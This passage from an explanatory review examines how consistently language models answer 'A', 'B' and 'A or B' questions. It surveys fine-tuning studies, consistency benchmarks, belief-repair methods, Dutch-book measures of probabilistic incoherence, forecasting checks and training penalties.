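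Ghosh and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B about single facts without supplying the list. It gave the same answer to both members of a pair 97 percent of the time, and its accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing. They didn't repeat this test with disjunctions, so their experiment doesn't show how models answer "A or B" questions when they must rely on what they learned in training.

### What fine-tuning changed

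For fine-tuning, the researchers used 4,000 questions from Freebase: 1,000 true statements, 1,000 false ones, 1,000 conjunctions and 1,000 disjunctions. They trained the models to answer correctly, not to compare answers with one another. They reasoned that if a model answers A, B and "A or B" correctly, those answers can't contradict each other.

Ghosh and colleagues report that average consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.88, but hardly any of this gain came from disjunctions. The following figures are averages of their scores for each type of question.

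| Type of question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| "A and B" | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| "A or B" | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The average for disjunctions also hides opposite changes in different models. Llama 2 13B became far more consistent but barely more accurate. On Freebase, it answered 24 percent of the disjunctions incorrectly but was inconsistent on only 3 percent, so for at least 21 percent it gave a wrong answer that agreed with its answers to the individual statements. Llama 2 7B and Gemma became less consistent, even though their accuracy mostly rose.

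These two models may have been consistent before fine-tuning because they said yes so often. A model that learns to reject false facts one at a time but still accepts a disjunction of two false facts will answer no, no, yes, which is a real mistake when the facts are in the prompt. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's consistency on disjunctions with the original list, but raised it slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93, when the researchers cut the list to 200 tokens.

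Scores after fine-tuning are risky to compare across types of question, because the researchers saved each model at several stages of training and then chose the best stage separately for each dataset and type of question. A model's score for single facts may therefore come from a different version than its score for disjunctions. Scores on two general language benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, also fell as training continued.

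On single facts, a clearer instruction gave the largest models much of the improvement in consistency that fine-tuning did. The researchers told the models to answer yes if the fact was in the list and no otherwise. Consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and from 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-4o. Perhaps some of the earlier inconsistency arose because it was unclear whether the models should answer from the list or from their own knowledge. The same instruction made the smaller Llama models less consistent.

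### Benchmarks from 2026

Tests like these are mostly too easy for newer models. Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *LogiConBench* that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95 percent accuracy on the older datasets, including the one by Ghosh and colleagues. They point out that those datasets use few logical rules and need only short chains of reasoning. BeliefBank, for instance, has two kinds of rule and needs one step of reasoning.

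However, a model can do well on individual questions and still contradict itself. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of logically related questions, 1,904 in all, from six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. Typical failures are accepting "if A, then B" but denying its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", and accepting a chain of implications but rejecting what follows from it. GPT-4.1 did best of eighteen models, answering 83.0 percent of the questions correctly, but it was consistent on only 46.7 percent of the sets. Across the models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points. The headline results include no separate figure for disjunctions.

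Part of this gap is arithmetic. A set contains about four questions on average, and a model that gets each one right with a probability of 0.83, independently of the others, will get all four right only 47 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because a set can also contain wrong answers that agree with each other. Still, ordinary mistakes scattered over the questions would produce about the score GPT-4.1 got, without a special weakness in relating one answer to another. But if the model drew its answers from a single body of beliefs, one might expect more of its mistakes to agree.

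*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of five questions each. The questions in a family are versions of one another, reworded with changes such as double negation, the passive voice or the contrapositive. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9 percent of the base questions right but was consistent on only 60.3 percent of the families. If its mistakes had been scattered at random at the base rate, it would have been consistent on about 95 percent. The failures clustered on particular forms, especially contrapositives, on which the model scored 72.4 percent. With more reasoning effort it was consistent on 85.4 percent of the families, and o4-mini, a model optimised for reasoning, reached 96.9 percent. The experiment shows how much the form of a question can matter, but it didn't test the effect of "or" because the rewordings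 didn't include disjunctions.

The benchmark in *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* comes closer to distinguishing contradiction from doubt. It counts cases in which a model accepts premises in separate queries and then denies a conclusion that follows from them. Across 3,200 groups of questions, seven models failed at rates between 17 and 58 percent. Saying yes to A and no to "A or B" would be a failure with a single premise. A failure with several premises may only be a case of the preface paradox, in which someone accepts each claim but denies that all of them are true. The rates varied with the depth and structure of the reasoning, but the overall figures do not separate failures with one premise from those with several, or disjunctions from other forms.

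Repeating queries and reminding the model of the premises when asking about the conclusion roughly halved the best models' failure rates. GPT-4's fell from 18.7 to 9.1 percent. But the reminder changes what the test measures, because the model no longer answers each question separately.

### Listing every consistent set of answers

Chen and colleagues wanted a harder test that they could extend indefinitely, so they wrote a program that builds statements from randomly chosen words and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". Each prompt shows the model two to five of these statements. In one task, the prompt also labels each statement true or false, and the model must decide whether the labels lead to a contradiction. In a harder task, the model must list every consistent labelling. For A, B and "A or B", the correct list would contain four of the eight possible labellings.

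When judging a given set of labels, the best models were usually right about 85 to 95 percent of the time. Listing all the consistent sets was much harder. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, GPT-5 produced exactly the right list in 34 percent of cases on average, with 51 percent for three statements and 16 percent for five. Most other models scored close to zero. Chen and colleagues report how often each operator occurs in the data, but not how well the models handled each one.

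There are reasons to doubt these scores, especially where "or" is involved. In the version of *LogiConBench* submitted for review, the description of the method treats "A or B" as implying A, when in fact A implies "A or B". The same mistake affects a worked example, whose three statements simplify to "A or B", A, and "C and not A". The example accepts labels that make A true and "A or B" false, which is impossible. It also rejects labels that make only "A or B" true, although these are correct whenever B is true and A and C are both false.

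If the program that produced the answer key made the same mistake, models that reasoned correctly were marked wrong. The review version has other oddities, such as accuracies above 100 percent in one table. GPT-4o scored only 33 percent when judging labels for two statements, where guessing would score 50. The errors may be confined to the write-up, and the published abstract still gives the 34 percent figure, but that figure is weak evidence of how well models understand disjunctions. The statements are also worded "Either (i) ... or (ii) ...", which invites the exclusive reading.

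This benchmark measures how well a model can work out which labels are compatible. It doesn't measure whether the model's own answers are consistent, and a perfect answer key wouldn't change that, because the model never has to answer whether A is true. A person can be good at this kind of logic problem and still hold contradictory opinions, and some people who are bad at it have consistent opinions.

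### BeliefBank and later repair methods

Researchers tried to remove contradictions automatically before most of these benchmarks existed. In 2021, Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, a store of weighted answers from a language model, and corrected the stored answers without changing the model. They supplied constraints between claims, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it.

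A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then looked for the set of true-or-false labels with the smallest total penalty. Reversing one of the model's answers also incurred a penalty, based on the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model says with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, and with confidence 0.6 that a poodle doesn't have a tail, and that breaking the constraint costs 0.8. Leaving both answers alone costs 0.8, reversing the answer about dogs costs 0.9, and reversing the answer about tails costs 0.6. The solver therefore changes the answer about tails. (The real system also rescaled the confidences to balance them against the constraints.)

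BeliefBank had a second mechanism, which added relevant stored answers to the prompt when asking the model a new question. For example, the model wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. In tests on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, the two mechanisms improved accuracy and consistency.

BeliefBank's main constraints were 1,836 implications and 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other, such as dogs and birds. Disjunctions appeared only in weaker constraints that reversed the implications, such as "if something has a tail, it is a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail". These constraints helped the solver choose between stored answers. The questions to the model were all simple sentences, so BeliefBank provides no evidence about how a model answers "A or B".

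Its method would also do harm in the rain case, where the person's credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 led to the answers no, no, yes. Suppose these answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and the penalty for breaking the rule for "or" is 1. The repair with the smallest penalty, 0.6, changes one of the two noes to yes, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The new answers would be consistent, but on average fewer would be correct, and the solver would have turned reasonable doubt into an arbitrary belief. This was less of a risk for BeliefBank because its questions were mostly about settled facts, such as whether poodles have tails.

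Later systems reduced the need for people to write the constraints. According to the summary of earlier methods in *LogiConBench*, ConCoRD (2022) used a classifier to judge how pairs of statements are related and passed the results to a MaxSAT solver. Maieutic Prompting (2022) had the model generate a tree of explanations and looked for the most consistent way to accept or reject them. REFLEX (2023), also by Kassner and colleagues, built a network of related beliefs by asking the model what would support each answer, then minimised contradictions. Calanzone and colleagues (2025) applied the constraints during training by penalising answers that conflict with given facts and rules.

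A method that looks for conflicts between pairs of statements will miss the contradiction when a model answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Any two of those answers are compatible, and only the three together are contradictory. The method can catch a yes to A with a no to "A or B", because those two answers conflict on their own. It would therefore find the contradictions that a model's doubt can't explain, but miss the pattern that doubt can explain.

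ConsistencyBench came with its own repair method, Consistency-Guided Decoding, which also uses a classifier to detect contradictions and then corrects them without retraining the model. Across 17 models, it raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 points, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy on individual questions rose by an average of 2.8 points, so the method did more than make wrong answers agree. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* gives no separate result for contradictions that involve "or".

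Repair can also aim to keep as many correct claims as possible. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tests, on sets of about 30 factual claims, whether locating the conflicts first preserves more of the valid claims than simply asking a model for a consistent set.

The most useful change for uncertain questions is to allow a third answer. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents 390 case files, each with several related questions, and lets the model answer that a claim follows from the file, is contradicted by it, or is left unknown. A solver checks whether the answers are consistent with each other and repairs them if they aren't. According to the abstract, the consistency of the answer sets rises from 0.56 to 0.94. Where a file contained too little information, the repair mostly helped by changing overconfident answers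 to "unknown". The total share of "unknown" answers stayed about the same, so the improvement didn't come from avoiding questions. If a file established only that it rained in at least one of two cities, a model could answer "unknown" for each city and "yes" for "at least one", and the solver would have nothing to repair.

### What a "no" leaves open

When a model can answer only yes or no, researchers have to decide what a no means. Kassner and colleagues defined a stored "false" as a belief that the claim's negation is true. A hesitant no therefore counted as a weak belief in the negation, and the store had no label for suspended judgement. Ghosh and colleagues recorded only the yes or no, and their definition of consistency applies equally to firm rejection and mere doubt.

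Asking about real negations is of limited help. In a smaller test, Ghosh and colleagues took 800 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and wrote a negation of each. Before fine-tuning, Gemma gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation 95 percent of the time, but its accuracy was only 73 percent.

These answers can come from doubt as well as disbelief. Someone who says yes only to claims they consider more likely than not will say no to a claim A, and yes to its negation, whether their credence in A is 0.4 or 0.01. If they also say no to B and yes to "A or B", their answers are equally inconsistent in either case. But at 0.4 their credences may be coherent, while at 0.01 their yes to "A or B" relies almost entirely on B. Only a measure of their confidence could distinguish the two cases.

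## Experiments on stated probabilities

When a model states probabilities instead of answering yes or no, researchers can often tell doubt from contradiction. Probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.7 for "A or B", as in the rain example, are coherent, but 0.01, 0.01 and 0.7 are not. Real forecasts rarely fit a probability distribution exactly, so researchers also need to measure how bad the misfit is. A common measure is how much money someone could make by betting against the model.

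### Betting against a forecast

A ticket on a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If a forecaster has to trade at their stated probabilities and gives the claim a probability of 0.4, a bettor can buy a ticket from them, or sell one to them, for 40 cents. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that guarantees the bettor a profit.

Suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 to A but only 0.5 to "A or B", and a ticket on a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on A for 60 cents, buys one on "A or B" from the forecaster for 50 cents, and is 10 cents ahead. If A is true, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If only B is true, the bettor collects a dollar. If neither is true, neither ticket pays. The bettor therefore gains at least 10 cents in every case.

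A forecaster can also assign too high a probability to "A or B". Suppose they assign 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.9 to "A or B". The bettor buys tickets on A and on B for 80 cents in total and sells a ticket on "A or B" for 90 cents. If the "A or B" ticket pays out, at least one of the bettor's tickets does too, so the bettor is again certain to gain at least 10 cents.

No Dutch book exists against 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. These numbers fit a distribution, and if that distribution gave the true chances, every ticket would be worth its price on average. Any set of trades would then have an average profit of zero, so it couldn't make money in every outcome. The same argument applies to every coherent forecaster. Less obviously, someone can always construct a Dutch book when no distribution fits the stated probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti published both results as a theorem in 1937.

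*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why this equivalence is useful for testing language models. A researcher who checks a list of rules may have left one out, but if no combination of bets at the stated probabilities gives a sure profit, those probabilities will pass every other test of coherence. Finding the best combination is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

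The prices need to be probabilities. Suppose a person has coherent credences of 0.4 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.7 in "A or B", and so answers no, no and yes. If those answers were treated as prices of 0, 0 and 1, a bettor could take free tickets on A and on B, sell the person a ticket on "A or B" for a dollar, and be sure of gaining at least a dollar. The bettor would have a Dutch book against the person even though the person's credences are coherent.

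### The largest sure profit

Doubling every stake doubles the profit, so a useful measure has to limit the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total to one ticket, which the bettor can split among the claims. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of claim *i*, and *b*ᵢ the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number meaning a sale. The profit from that claim is *b*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) if it is true and −*b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ if it is false. The measure is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee while |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … is at most 1. For the forecaster who gave 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "A or B", the measure is 0.05, because the bettor can guarantee 10 cents on two tickets, or 5 cents per ticket.

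This number is also a distance. It equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecast coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. Moving 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 each would be enough, a change of 0.05. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The bettor wants the highest profit in the worst outcome. This is the same as the highest average profit under the worst probability distribution, since an average can't be lower than the worst case.
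2. By a standard result, the minimax theorem, the value stays the same if an opponent picks the distribution first and the bettor then responds.
3. Once the distribution is fixed, the bettor does best by staking everything on the claim whose stated probability is furthest from it. The average profit is exactly that gap.
4. The opponent therefore picks the distribution whose largest gap is smallest, which is the nearest coherent forecast.

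Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their share-price data that they call particularly incoherent. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall between −1 and 0 on a standardised scale, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two ranges don't overlap and together make up the third, so the third probability should be 0.7833, which is 0.0334 lower than the model's figure. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the smaller ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the larger one gains a third of that difference, or about 0.011, and all later payments cancel. The nearest coherent forecast raises the first two probabilities to about 0.411 and 0.394 and lowers the third to about 0.806.

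### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar took 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date) from August to December 2025. For each, they showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall in each single range, each pair of ranges, and each set of three. They asked each of these fourteen questions in a separate session.

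Ten of the fourteen events are unions of two or three ranges. Logically, they are disjunctions whose parts can't be true together, so the experiment largely tests how models assign probabilities to disjunctions. But some questions didn't contain the word "or", because the prompts described the complement of a range as a return that "does not fall" in it.

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, had the lowest mean profit of the fifteen models, at 0.002. A bettor could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, at 0.199. A coherent forecaster would score 0, and one who answered 0.5 to all fourteen questions would score 0.25, because at least one of four exclusive ranges must have a probability of 0.25 or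 less.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91. But the models hardly differed in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, while the highest mean profit was about a hundred times the lowest. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Some models were also trained on data from after the dates in question, and a model that had memorized some outcomes could have done better on both measures.

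### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and added sixteen questions about their joint behaviour, the sure profit rose by a further 0.0024 on average, more than the model's whole score in the basic experiment. This proves little by itself, because adding questions can never lower the sure profit. They therefore compared sets of eight questions. In the linked sets, four questions asked how likely it was that stock A would be in a given range while stock B was in each of its four possible ranges. These four probabilities must add up to the probability that A is in its range. In the other sets, the joint questions were spread over different events and never covered all four cases for any one of them. The sure profit was about 0.001 higher in the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

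Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer on all five runs to 95 percent of the questions, and averaging the runs helped only modestly. Putting all fourteen questions into one query reduced the sure profit to about the level of rounding error. So the model could give coherent probabilities when asked all the questions together, but the answers it gave one at a time weren't reliably consistent with each other.

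Irrelevant remarks further increased incoherence, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar inserted a short note from the person requesting the forecast, saying, for example, that they'd had coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 percent. Most of the seven notes raised incoherence significantly. The largest increases came from a note in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent, and from one in which the requester felt really optimistic.

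A remark could make a model more optimistic about a stock without making it incoherent, as long as all its answers changed consistently with one another. They didn't, possibly because the remark pulled each answer towards the same number. Suppose a model would give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 to two ranges that don't overlap, and 0.7 to their union. If a mention of 70 percent moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7, the two ranges get 0.34 and 0.43, which add up to 0.77, while the union stays at 0.7.

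Giving the model a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made its probabilities less incoherent, but telling it to count those returns and start from the proportions made them more incoherent, as did adding a relevant news headline. All these variations used GPT-OSS-120B and stock returns, so the results might differ for other models and subjects.

### Newer models and unstated causes

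Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including some of the newest, on a rule that also adds up exclusive parts. Suppose a model reads that a news source has reported some claim X, along with a record of how often the source's past reports were right. The source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which from the record. X is true exactly when "X is true and the source is careful" or "X is true and the source is careless" is true, so

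P(X) = P(careful) × P(X if careful) + P(careless) × P(X if careless)

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared the direct answer on X with the sum. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, they differed by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Potash mainly measured the gaps in log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. On that scale, the least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had gaps about three to five times as large as those of the other two. Almost all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of X and "not X" add up to 1. They also did well when the prompt stated every number and they only had to calculate.

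A gap can arise because a model's answers shift with the phrasing of a question, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained after allowing for such shifts. Some of the gap clearly remained in four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, where the remaining gap was small. Most of GLM 5.3's incoherence was instability, which averaging over several answers would reduce. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap as GLM 5.3, but asking it again would not have removed the gap.

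Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. As with other consistency checks, the gap doesn't show which estimate to trust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was badly incoherent, its direct answer was usually the worse one, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the sum was worse on average.

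These were questions about hidden causes, and none asked for the probability of "A or B" as such.

### Forecasting questions with "or"

The most direct tests of "A or B" are older. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues collected forecasting questions from prediction markets, generated others from news articles, and used GPT-4o to combine related questions into new ones. They then ran ten checks, and three of those involved disjunctions. OR tests the bounds on "A or B" derived earlier, and ANDOR tests the identity that links "A or B" to "A and B". BUT tests a sum of exclusive parts:

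P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

Paleka and colleagues also measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee, but their bettor trades with a market whose prices move with each trade according to a logarithmic formula. This makes the measure more sensitive for probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, and both forecasters would score 0.05 on Andrews and Sarkar's measure. On the logarithmic measure, they score about 0.010 and 0.057. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if it scored 0.01 or more, which is roughly the first forecaster's score.

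The table shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed several of the checks, and how strongly violations of each check correlated with worse Brier scores across the forecasters. The ranges cover both question sets and two ways of scoring violations.

| Check | What it compares | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with worse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | "A or B" with the limits set by A and B | 48–50% | −0.31 to 0.24 |
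| ANDOR | A plus B with "A or B" plus "A and B" | 57–71% | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| BUT | "A or B" with A plus "B and not A" | 60–80% | 0.20 to 0.77 |
| AND | "A and B" with the limits set by A and B | 23–27% | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| COND | "A and B" with A times "B if A" | 41–70% | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| PARAPHRASE | A with a rewording of A | 53–61% | 0.13 to 0.61 |

o1-mini did about twice as badly on the "or" check as on the "and" check, but the "or" check is easier to fail when A and B are both unlikely. The lower limit for "A and B" is then zero, so a forecast can fail only by being too high, whereas a forecast for "A or B" can also be too low. If most of the claims were unlikely, this would account for some of the difference. The PARAPHRASE result is another reason for caution, because a model that often gives different probabilities for two wordings of the same question will break other rules for the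 same reason.

The OR rate also combines two different mistakes. If a model's forecast for "A or B" is lower than its forecast for A, it may answer yes to A and no to "A or B". If its forecast for "A or B" is higher than the sum of its forecasts for A and B, it may answer no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", and in that case the pattern would be a sign of incoherence after all.

It is harder to say why the OR score revealed so little about accuracy when the COND score revealed so much. Part of the reason may be that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes OR, ANDOR and AND, but fails BUT, because 0.5 isn't equal to 0.5 + 0.5, and COND, because 0.5 isn't equal to 0.5 × 0.5. So a lack of information can improve scores on OR and ANDOR but worsen them on BUT and COND. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same forecaster passes AND, and the AND score tracked accuracy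 fairly well. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

The calculation that finds the best bets against a forecast also finds a coherent forecast to replace it. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates logically related ones, such as the negation, and asks an ordinary model (GPT-4o-mini in their experiments) for a forecast on each. It then computes the coherent set of forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the model's own, and returns the new forecast for the original question. The procedure can also run on its own output, up to four times in these experiments.

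The repair worked on the checks that Paleka and colleagues used for it, best on negation and less well on rewordings. Even on those checks, success wasn't guaranteed. Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The repaired forecast for the question averages the first two numbers, giving about 0.55, and the repaired forecast for the paraphrase averages the last two, giving about 0.65, so the repaired forecasts still disagree.

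The repaired forecasts failed to improve on other checks because making the forecasts for A and "not A" add up to 1 does not constrain how the forecast for A relates to the one for "A or B". To limit cost, the experiments used only three of the ten checks for repair, and none of the three was about disjunctions.

The failure to improve accuracy is more surprising, because a theorem seems to guarantee an improvement. If a set of forecasts is incoherent, moving it to the nearest coherent set (by squared distance) lowers the total squared error whatever happens. But the guarantee applies only to the total across all the questions, and the reduction may be very small. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.5 to rain in Lisbon and 0.6 to no rain, the correction changes these to 0.45 and 0.55.

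| | Error on "rain" | Error on "no rain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains, before repair | 0.2500 | 0.3600 | 0.6100 |
| It rains, after repair | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.6050 |
| It stays dry, before repair | 0.2500 | 0.1600 | 0.4100 |
| It stays dry, after repair | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.4050 |

The total falls by 0.005 whether or not it rains, but if it does, the forecast for rain is worse than before. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, so the repair isn't guaranteed to improve its result. The repair uses only the model's existing answers, so it adds no information about the weather.

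### A pull towards the middle

Some incoherent probability judgments err in a consistent direction. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England on a random day in 2025. They asked for the probabilities of the single events and of combinations with "and", "or" and "not", then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these sums correspond to the later ANDOR and BUT checks.

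When people's probability estimates are combined in sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the results are close to zero on average. Sums with an extra added term, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), come out too high. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four models, though the larger ones deviated less.

Their preferred explanation is that each answer is a compromise between an underlying coherent probability and a prior centred on one half. In their model, a judge imagines *N* cases, counts how many fit the claim, and mixes the result with a prior of strength β. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

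(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

If *N* = 8, β = 1 and the underlying probabilities are those from the rain example, the answers move a fifth of the way from those probabilities towards 0.5.

| Claim | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| B and not A | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 0.66 |

These answers pass OR, since 0.66 lies between 0.42 and 0.84. They also pass ANDOR exactly, since 0.42 + 0.42 equals 0.66 + 0.18. However, they fail BUT, because 0.42 + 0.34 is 0.76 and the answer for "A or B" is 0.66. A model could therefore have a systematic bias on disjunctions that two of the three disjunction checks would never detect.

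The prompts used a plain "or", which could be read as "one or the other but not both". That reading alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would shift both kinds of sum by the same amount. Another account, in which random errors corrupt the imagined cases, fits the models' answers about equally well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the first account because they see a parallel between predicting the next word and updating a prior, though they present this parallel as a conjecture.

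A pull towards one half can't explain all incoherence in newer models. It would make the probabilities of mutually exclusive parts add up to more than the probability of the whole, but in the share-price example they added up to less. Potash also found that Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give it a higher one.

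### Disjunctions rated below one of their parts

People commit a disjunction fallacy when they judge "A or B" less likely than A or than B. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the same task as a large group of human participants, with profiles to match theirs. The humans committed several types of fallacy, while GPT-5 committed only single fallacies, which for a disjunction means rating it less likely than one of its parts but not both. But GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

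If GPT-5 said yes to every statement it rated above some threshold, and that threshold fell between its probability for one part and its lower probability for "A or B", it would say yes to the part and no to "A or B". Doubt can't explain that contradiction. The result also means that good results on negation, the easiest check to run, don't guarantee good results on disjunctions. Imannezhad and colleagues report that GPT-5's overall pattern fits early models of human judgement based on quantum probability better than later versions that add noise. That would make the fallacies systematic, rather than the scattered errors we would expect from careless answering.

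The rule that GPT-5 broke is a case of a more general one, that a claim can't be more probable than anything it implies. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested another case in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, mainly with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared the model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, when the prompt supplied the answer to the first. Someone who can answer "Where was the director of this film born?" can also answer it when told who the director is, so the model's confidence shouldn't fall when the prompt names the director.

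When Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of sixteen sampled answers that agreed, it fell on 31 percent of the questions. When they asked the model to write down a probability, it fell on only 4.9 percent. The lower figure is not a real improvement, because the written probabilities were nearly all close to 1 and so could hardly violate this rule. On short factual questions, the model's written confidences in its different answers added up to about 6 on average, although only one answer to each question could be right. The model gave each number just after producing the answer, which may have raised its stated confidence.

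Matta and colleagues point out that a violation may occur because the model's underlying beliefs are incoherent or because the method measures them inaccurately. Some of the 31 percent could also be due to chance, since sixteen samples give only a rough estimate.

### Training models against Dutch books

Andrews proposes using the size of a Dutch book as a penalty during training. A program would generate events with known logical relations, ask the model for their probabilities, compute the largest sure profit a bettor could make from those probabilities, and adjust the model to reduce it. Nobody would have to supply correct answers. The penalty would change continuously with the model's probabilities and reach zero only when they were coherent. Andrews presents no experiments and stresses that the penalty can't replace other training signals.

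*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports a first set of experiments on small models, by a single author and without outside peer review. Dragonevskiy trained the main model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer factual questions, with a penalty for two kinds of Dutch book. The first kind exploits probabilities for a claim and its negation that don't add up to 1, and the second exploits different probabilities for the same claim in two question formats.

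The penalty almost eliminated incoherence about negations, but in two of the four training runs, accuracy on questions that required chaining facts together fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two ways a model can lose accuracy while satisfying the penalty perfectly. It can set every probability to 0.5, or it can adopt extreme probabilities that agree with each other but no longer match the facts.

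Adding a second penalty, for squared error on claims known to be true or false, mostly solved the problem. Over ten runs, the median sure profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained on the factual questions alone. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85 and 83 percent, and eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. The second penalty accounts for part of the improvement, since using it without the Dutch-book penalty reduced the sure profit on negations to 0.12, but it did not improve consistency between formats.

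Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training inherently produces some incoherence. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it usually use more formal language. A model that predicts such text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Both numbers are correct predictions of the text that follows. But a bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 0.3 and sell it at 0.7, profiting whether or not the claim is true, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

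None of these experiments trained or tested the models on "A or B". The closest was the first experiment, which tested "A and B" without training on it. The average sure profit on "A and B" was 0.07 both before and after training with the Dutch-book penalty, so what the model learned about negation apparently didn't carry over. A larger, unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion parameters looked almost perfectly coherent on most patterns, but it was also close to certain of nearly every answer, and Dragonevskiy concludes that some of its coherence was just overconfidence.

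Training for accuracy may be the more effective way to improve consistency. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly, and that its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell, although the training never targeted consistency.

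## How wording and readout change the answer

A model can give inconsistent answers about A, B and "A or B" without having inconsistent beliefs. It may have interpreted "or" in a sense the researcher didn't intend, or the method used to extract the answer (the readout) may have distorted it. Researchers can test for both by changing the wording or the readout while keeping the proposition the same.

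### How "Is A or B true?" can go wrong

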